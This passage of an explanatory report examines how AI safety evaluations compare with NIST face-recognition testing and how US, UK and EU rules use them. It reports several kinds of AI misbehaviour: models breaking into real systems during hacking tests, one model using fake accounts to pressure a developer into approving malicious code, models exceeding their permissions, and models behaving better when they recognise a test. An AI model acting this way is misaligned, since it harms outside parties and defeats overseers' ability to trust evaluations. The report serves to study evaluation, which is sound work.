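| False alarms | 2% | 6% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 | 0.070 | 0.079 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 0.120 | 0.099 |

Model A ranks above Model B if a miss counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but below it if a miss counts as 100 times as bad. A fire department that worries more about misses than the test's designers did could pick the wrong model from the leaderboard.

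AITE doesn't yet offer a choice of models because it started with results from only one, which NIST lists as "Example Model 1". NIST plans to add tests and models in four phases: a very limited number, then a small number, then a large number, and finally continuous growth. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets but has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on who takes part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

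AITE is not a safety evaluation. A model could do well on all three tasks and still help somebody break into a bank's computers.

### What federal agencies must ask vendors for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for what agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers language models and carries out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", so it mainly concerns whether they are truthful and politically neutral.

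An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased outputs. The summary document, often called a model card, may include benchmark scores, but the developer decides which tests to run and which scores to report. An agency that wants more can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo does not require an independent test, a minimum score or a CAISI result.

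Federal buyers of AI are therefore in roughly the same position as buyers of face recognition before the first vendor test in 2000, with little information except companies' own figures. A model card can give more detail than a 1990s sales brochure, but the buyer still can't compare two developers that chose different tests. OMB acknowledges that agencies often buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

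Agencies are supposed to make the memo's requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems as well. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wants to test AI products itself. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have let the government run automated tests at any time on an AI system "as deployed and configured for government users". The tests could have covered bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose. The government would not have had to disclose the tests, and it could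 have suspended the system until the contractor fixed any problems.

Companies objected to much of the March draft, and GSA issued a revised one in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the revised draft kept the unannounced tests. The government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. Contractors would have to give at least 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model.

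Tests like these could solve two problems that NIST's face-recognition test leaves to buyers. The government would test the product it uses, rather than a possibly better version that the vendor submitted to a laboratory. It could also test again after an update, whereas the Virginia State Police relied on a NIST score while their software updated itself. But if the government keeps the results private, other buyers learn nothing from them. A contractor could also lose a contract over a test it had never seen, with little chance to check for mistakes before the government acted.

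Purchasing terms can also undermine a developer's safeguards. The March draft barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the company's own discretionary policies. GSA dropped that rule in June, but Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to document cases in which models decline government-relevant requests, since built-in safety policies could still cause disputes over neutrality.

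GSA issued the final clause on October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on October 19 and includes further changes that industry groups had requested. The drafts are therefore an imperfect guide to the terms now in force. The March draft did not require a CAISI result, and Pullin and colleagues describe no such requirement in the June version.

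CAISI is connected to purchasing through USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try AI models before their agencies decide what to buy. Under an agreement announced in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center helps GSA develop ways to evaluate models in employees' work. It will contribute to guidelines for assessing models before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* adds that the center will choose and interpret benchmarks.

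This is similar to the help NIST gave Customs and Border Protection with algorithms and thresholds. It may well influence what agencies buy, but no known federal purchasing rule requires vendors to get a passing grade from CAISI before selling to them. AI therefore has no equivalent yet of the FBI's entry requirement or Virginia's 98 percent accuracy minimum.

### Testing by agreement

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) can't order a developer to hand over a model. Its web page of the same name describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. NIST announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They gave the center access to major new models before and after release.

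The center also works with companies that write tests. Under a February 2025 research agreement, Scale AI, which builds evaluations for governments and businesses, developed DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two-thirds correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

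Scale withheld the questions from developers for the same reason NIST withholds its photographs. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The government chose chemistry, and Fenkell said the government should also decide what to do about the results. DualChem has no pass mark, and it isn't obvious what one would be, because a right answer may help an honest chemist and a poisoner equally.

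CAISI is small and has had an unsettled year. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

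Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress the center's findings. Supporters think that moving closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Both sides may be right. NIST's face-recognition results were credible partly because the agency published everything it measured, even when the results were embarrassing. Publishing everything would be harder for evaluators who report to the people deciding whether to restrict a model.

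CAISSI has already become less open. ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the center's reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. Some of its work is still public. NIST is seeking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. CAISSI's page also still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, but a federal buyer is more likely to want an up-to-date report on an American model.

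Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to write the center into law. That would make the center harder for an administration to close.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gives the main role in testing models before release to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. NIST is only one of the bodies the responsible agencies must consult.

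Under the order, the agencies first develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold on it. A developer may then ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar model.

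Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days. The 30 days in the final version come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

A vendor that exceeded Virginia's 98 percent threshold could sell to the police, but an AI developer whose model exceeds the NSA's threshold gets extra scrutiny and perhaps a delay. The order sets out how to identify a powerful model and who should see it first, but it doesn't define a failing result or specify what should happen if a serious problem emerges during the 30 days. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify.

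The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and a White House official said they finished on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

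Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. If it published its hacking problems, developers could train on them, and criminals would learn which attacks it worries about most. NIST also keeps its test photographs secret, but it publishes its rules and results, so vendors and buyers can argue about whether a score measures the right thing. Outsiders can't do that with an unpublished framework.

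Secrecy also makes it harder to catch the evaluator's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It adds that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot to a company. It proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners and that federally funded research centers with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Review by these centers would take extra time and money, but it wouldn't require making the test public.

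In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump also asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used other means to take two models off the market.

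On June 12, the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). The Commerce Department used export controls to impose the measure, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that serves customers over the internet can't easily check their nationality, which may be why the ban took the models away from everyone. The models returned on July 1. The measure was part of what RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes as a shift toward limiting the release and export of advanced models.

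Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. RANE reports that the company limited the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become "the long-term default", but called it the best way to work toward wider access.

Lee concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The argument is that once the government had shown it could withdraw a leading model overnight, the next developer had a strong reason to seek approval before release, whether or not any law required it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August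 framework "voluntary" in name only. The two organizations usually disagree about regulation, so their agreement is some evidence for this view.

The government can answer that the order created no licensing requirement, which seems legally correct. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But export controls have their own legal basis, so limits on the order don't necessarily protect a developer from them. A developer can decline to take part in the framework and still worry about what the Commerce Department will do next.

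The word "licensing" only partly fits. Developers now have reason to wait for permission, as license applicants do. But license applicants can normally find out what the test is, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. The government has published none of this for AI models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Anthropic ban the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

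It is also unclear how much evaluations influenced either decision. The administration finished the framework about seven weeks after it acted against Anthropic, so that action can't have followed the completed process. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the ban to security fears. Transformer suspects the motive was a long-running feud over Anthropic's attempt to limit military uses of its models. That is speculation, but a published test result would have helped the government refute it.

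The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful about the order. The order rules out a mandatory system, but the paper argues that a workable one would need a government benchmark for dangerous capability. If Congress later gave an agency the power to block releases, the agency could start with a test that already existed. While the test is classified, though, it is hard to judge whether it would be good enough for that purpose.

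### What Britain and the European Union can compel

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute tests models before release only because developers agree to give it access. It has no power to demand a model or to delay a launch, whatever its tests find. Its main advantage is a larger budget, so it can afford more tests and more staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News.

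The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legally binding duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

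The developer can run these evaluations itself, so the scores may not be comparable across companies. But the European Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and carry out its own evaluation. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted, the act gave the Commission these enforcement powers from August 2, 2026, and gave providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

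| Can the government... | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| get access to a model? | By agreement | By agreement | Yes, for an evaluation under the AI Act |
| make developers test for dangerous capabilities? | Not under the June order | No general duty | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| stop or withdraw a model? | It did so in June 2026 with export controls | The institute cannot | Yes, under the AI Act |
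| require a government test result before release? | Not formally | No | No |

European developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The Commission would usually act on a model already in use, as the US government did in June, but it would follow published rules, and developers could appeal to the EU's courts.

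## Can a safety evaluation measure what a buyer or regulator needs to know?

A safety evaluation can measure only part of what a buyer or regulator needs to know. It can show that an AI model is capable of something dangerous, or that the model broke the rules during a test, but it is much worse at showing that a model is safe enough to buy or release.

A single test score also rarely meets the needs of both buyers and regulators. A buyer wants to know how a product will behave in its own offices with the developer's safeguards on. A regulator may want to know the worst that somebody could do with the model after getting around those safeguards.

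### Nobody agrees on the right answer

In NIST's test, a vendor's software compares two photographs, and NIST has records of whether they show the same person. A few of those records are wrong, but NIST can still use them to calculate a useful error rate.

There is no such record for whether an AI system is "safe enough". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In a 2025 outline for an international standard on AI testing, NIST chose not to prescribe methods because they were changing too fast.

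Well-informed people can therefore disagree about what the same evidence means, whereas checking whether a face-recognition score has crossed a threshold takes only arithmetic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

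Even an obvious failure can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and gave them real access. The incidents could be blamed on the test builder's mistake or on a fault in the models. According to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked that back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled this better.

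It was probably some of both. The models had reason to believe that nothing they did was real, which makes the break-ins less alarming. But an AI agent in an office will also sometimes get wrong information about what it is connected to, and a buyer would want it to notice the error.

### How many clean runs are enough?

NIST can compare millions of pairs of photographs, so it can measure an error that happens once in a million comparisons. But a test of an AI agent may take hours per run, and somebody then has to work out what the agent did.

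Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000. The chance that it gets through 100 test runs without a single failure is

0.999^100 = 90%

A hundred runs without a failure are weak evidence that a model's failure rate is below one in 1,000. To be 95 percent confident of that, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If government employees gave the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day.

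Finding the failures is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the four break-ins. It had missed a group of runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth break-in. A wider search of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review and found nothing else as serious. NIST never has this problem, because its program counts every score on the wrong side of the threshold.

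### What exactly did the evaluator test?

A company sends NIST one file, which doesn't change during the test. The file may differ from the product on sale, but at least NIST knows what it tested. An AI model's behavior also depends on the instructions it receives, the tools it can use, how long it may reason and which safeguards surround it. The developer can change most of these after the test.

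The setup used to run a test can have a large effect on a model's score. In ARC-AGI-3, which measures capability rather than safety, a model explores puzzle-like environments and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent.

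ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its results for an earlier version of the model, from September. The standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
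|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The reasoning setting makes a big difference in the standard setup and almost none in the adapted one. In the standard setup, a buyer who chose the medium setting to save money would have paid more for a worse result. The whole test cost about $48,000 at the medium setting and $26,000 at the maximum, because the model solved the puzzles in fewer steps when it reasoned longer.

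OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent score near the top. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes a little too far in crediting the setup, which mainly lets the model keep its own reasoning. Both scores are real. The standard setup is a fairer way to compare developers, while the adapted one is a better guide for a customer who will use the model that way.

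For a regulator, the gap between the two shows that tests can understate dangerous abilities. If an evaluator tests hacking with a setup that discards the model's earlier reasoning, the score may badly understate what a criminal with a better setup could do. A face-recognition score also depends on its threshold, but NIST can run the same comparisons at every threshold and publish the whole trade-off, whereas nobody can list every way to set up an AI agent.

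### Tests without the safeguards

Evaluators often switch off the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic says this is standard for hacking tests. This makes sense if the purpose is to find out what the model can do, because someone who stole the model might remove its safeguards too.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

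Nine in 43 runs is 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. Even the lower figure is worrying for a regulator. But an agency that buys Claude Fable 5, the version with safeguards, can't conclude that its own copy will misbehave in a fifth of tasks. The agency probably won't ask for break-ins, and the safeguards may stop some of the bad behavior, though the test doesn't show how much.

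Comparisons between models have the same problem. OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, but Sol was tested "without production safeguards". A reader needs to know whether Astra's safeguards were also off before crediting the whole improvement to the model.

The British institute no longer gives models internet access by default. This is a sensible precaution, but a model without internet access can't pressure a real developer, so a later model might get a better result just because the test changed. NIST avoided a similar problem in 2018 by repeating its 2013 test exactly. An evaluator could do the same with an AI model if the old test is still safe to run and the developer still offers the old model.

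### When the model recognizes the test

Face-recognition software gives a pair of photographs the same similarity score in NIST's laboratory as at an airport. It cannot detect whether it is being tested, and it has no goals that doing so would serve. An AI model may detect signs of a test, such as an unusually tidy computer network or a task that nobody would set at work. If it behaves better when it detects them, its score will overstate how well it behaves in actual use.

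Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and it is already causing disputes about results. Anthropic and the British institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater evaluation awareness.

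An invented example shows why the scores alone can't settle this. Assume that a model never breaks the rules when it recognizes a test.

| | Older model | Newer model, better trained | Newer model, better at spotting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules when it sees no sign of a test | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Recognizes the test | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| Breaks the rules in the test | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

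Both newer models look ten times safer than the old one, but in ordinary use the first is ten times safer and the second is no safer than the old one.

An evaluator could distinguish the two newer models by making the test more realistic. If both recognized only half the runs as tests, the first would break the rules in 0.5 percent of runs and the second in 5 percent. Real internet access makes a test harder to tell from real work, but it also caused nine runs in the British test to affect people outside it.

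A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it look worse. The Claude models that broke into real systems had been told they were in a simulation, and they might have been more careful if they had known the systems were real. So an evaluator can't correct for this belief by applying a fixed penalty to every score.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", which leaves a regulator without a number to work with. Until someone can reliably measure how often models recognize that they are being tested, a low rate of bad behavior in tests deserves less trust than a low error rate from NIST. A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because success shows that the model has the ability, while a model that fails may lack the ability or may have held back.

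### Secret questions solve one problem

NIST withholds its test photographs and AITE's data from developers, and Scale AI withholds the DualChem questions. This guards against contamination, in which a model scores well because the questions or answers were in its training data.

Keeping questions secret does little about the other problems. A secret question still needs a right answer and still produces different scores in different setups. It can also look like a test question even if the model has never seen it.

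Developers can also train a model to do well on a type of test without having any of its questions. Cotra notes that companies report results on tests of whether models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A face-recognition developer who trains on other people's mugshots usually ends up with software that is better at mugshots, which is what a police department wants. Training an AI model on imitation safety tests, however, may produce one that behaves well mainly in situations that resemble safety tests.

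Test questions are also harder to keep secret. NIST runs face-recognition software on its own computers, but METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before the model's release using an API, a connection for sending requests to a model that runs elsewhere. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them. A government could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to trust the government with its most valuable file.

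Questions can also become too easy. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do, but didn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still judged, partly from other evidence, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

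*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in tests of biological knowledge that people could use for good or harm. The researchers used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Many of the tasks no longer helped tell the models apart because every model got them right. The harder tasks still separated the models, and most of the recent gains were on hard tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real risks. An average over all the questions would have hidden much of that change, so a regulator should ask for results on the hard questions separately.

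### Who gets to see the evidence?

Anyone can check a face-recognition vendor's claim against NIST's published table, but much of the evidence about AI safety belongs to the developer, and outsiders see only part of it.

Information left out of a public report can change a reader's conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The three reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

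The reviewers still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator who heard only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss this reasoning and these doubts, and wouldn't know that the conclusion will probably stop holding as models improve.

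Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

METR got more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could show readers less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, and arguably a safety one, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that had several plausible interpretations. METR did at least negotiate the right to say that Anthropic had removed something, and published a table of what it could and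 couldn't discuss.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report gives this some support. The review, published in May 2026, found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR thought the report's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. An outsider who saw only the report's summary of the survey probably could not have found the mistake.

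Outside review also seems to make developers check their own work. Anthropic was assembling records to share with METR when it found the group of test runs it had missed.

### What three government projects could help decide

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published evaluations of named models, including one that covered several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A report like this could help an agency decide whether to let its employees use a particular model. The tested model may also match the buyer's unusually closely, because DeepSeek has released its main models as files that anyone can download. The evaluator and the buyer can have exactly the same model, which almost never happens in face recognition. The buyer still has to choose its own instructions, tools and safeguards, and the report applies only to the versions the center tested.

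DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the center, could help a developer or regulator decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. The most useful result for that decision comes from *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), which reports that participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent on the tasks without a model and 48 percent with one. Models average 50 percent on their own, close to the score of participants who used one, so those participants may mostly have passed on the models' answers.

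Whether a gain of 16 percentage points is dangerous depends on what people could do without the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that evaluators should measure the risk a model adds beyond existing tools and identify which obstacle it removes. If a search engine and a textbook would produce the same gain, withholding the model protects nobody. A would-be poisoner also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a set of questions can't test.

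Sehwag also found only a weak connection between a model recognizing that a question could serve a harmful purpose and refusing to answer it. FedScoop reports that Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find them. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals as the only safeguard. It is less useful for choosing which model to buy, because these questions all have legitimate uses, and a model that refused them would frustrate a chemistry laboratory.

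NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, sets out a four-stage method for organizations to design their own tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organization ends up with a set of "Events" and "Tools" for testing its system. These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the qualities it wants to measure. NIST asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment by October 6.

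An unemployment office, for instance, might want to know whether a chatbot gives correct advice and whether staff catch its mistakes. It could have employees play claimants with known circumstances, then check the chatbot's answers and the staff's corrections. The results would help the office decide whether to use that chatbot for that job. This is closer to testing a face-recognition system at the border crossing where it will be used than to checking its rank on a leaderboard.

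ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. But two offices that use different tests can't compare their results, and a regulator can't set one passing score for both. Tailored tests also take staff and money. Many of Virginia's police departments couldn't afford face recognition, let alone a test of it, and small agencies may have the same trouble with AI.

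### Bad products are easier to identify

Still, an imperfect test can be useful. A buyer often needs only a reason to reject the worst products, and one clear failure can be enough. An agency that wanted an agent to work unsupervised on the open internet, without extra safeguards, could reject Mythos 5 based on the British test, whether the true failure rate was 11 or 35 percent.

Face-recognition testing supports this reply. A poor NIST score is a strong reason not to buy a system, even though a high score doesn't prove that the system will work in the street. Similarly, an AI model that leaks confidential files in a simple test will probably leak them in an office, where conditions are more complicated.

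The failure does have to occur under conditions that resemble the buyer's. A test with the safeguards off, or one that tells the model nothing is real, could lead a buyer to reject a product that would have behaved acceptably in use. Before rejecting the product, the buyer should repeat the test with the settings it plans to use. This takes far less testing than proving the product safe, because a serious problem that occurs in one run in five will probably show up within a dozen runs.

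Tests of dangerous abilities can also show that a model poses little risk, if it fails tasks much easier than a real attack despite a good setup and a serious effort to get its best performance. METR's judgments of low risk rest largely on this kind of evidence. But the method works only while models keep failing, and Mythos 5 has already done too well on METR's hardest software tasks for those tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities.

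## What would purchasing and licensing pressure do to safety evaluations?

Purchasing and licensing rules would give AI developers the same choices that face-recognition vendors had: improve the product, advertise the best result, submit a special version for testing, or not take part. Licensing would also tempt developers to make a product look less capable than it is, a temptation those vendors never had. Evaluators would come under pressure too, because most of them can test a leading model only with its developer's consent.

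### One score from 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023 with academic backing, provides the clearest evidence of how AI developers treat an important test. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. The scores have no legal force, but the press and the industry have followed them closely.

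In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, the start-up Reka one, and university laboratories none.

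Meta then entered a variant of Llama 4 on the public leaderboard that differed from the model it released. Singh and colleagues point out that a model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use. NIST's rules also allow a company to submit software it doesn't sell, but the face-recognition record has no case this clear.

A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the highest score raises its published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, because different visitors ask different questions. The researchers demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models between them.

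Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95 percent margin, luck moves a score by a standard deviation of roughly 11 points, and the expected gain from picking the best of several identical copies is:

| Identical copies tested | Average gain from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

Real versions also differ in quality, so a developer can gain more by choosing the best one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them, although the margins of error overlap. The paper's simulations suggest bigger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 from testing 20. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize.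 They disclose this, and anyone allowed to enter two copies of a model could repeat their main experiment.

Picking the best of several versions can be legitimate. If the developer sells the top-scoring version, customers get the one voters preferred, though its score is somewhat inflated. They lose out when the developer sells a different version.

The Arena also gave some developers material to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

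NIST prevents most of this by limiting submissions, publishing all results and testing on secret photographs. Singh and colleagues recommend two similar rules for the Arena, which would publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

### Advertising, improving and staying away

AI companies take turns in first place much as face-recognition vendors do. A Google model reached the top of the Arena on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model on November 20, and another Google model on November 21. In March 2025, OpenAI and xAI both reached the top on the same day. A week is too short to build a new model, so the researchers suspect that the companies were testing several versions at once.

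Purchasing and licensing pressure is most likely to produce real improvement when a developer can pass a test only by making the product better. For instance, an agency could test whether a model fills in the agency's forms correctly, using new forms each time. Tying contracts or licenses to tests of good behavior is riskier because of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize it is being tested and behave differently than it would in normal use.

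It is sometimes legitimate to test a special version of a model. OpenAI gives outside testers early versions of its models, and in biology and cybersecurity it lets them test models with and without safeguards. Regulators and buyers need results for different versions, so a rule has to specify which version to test.

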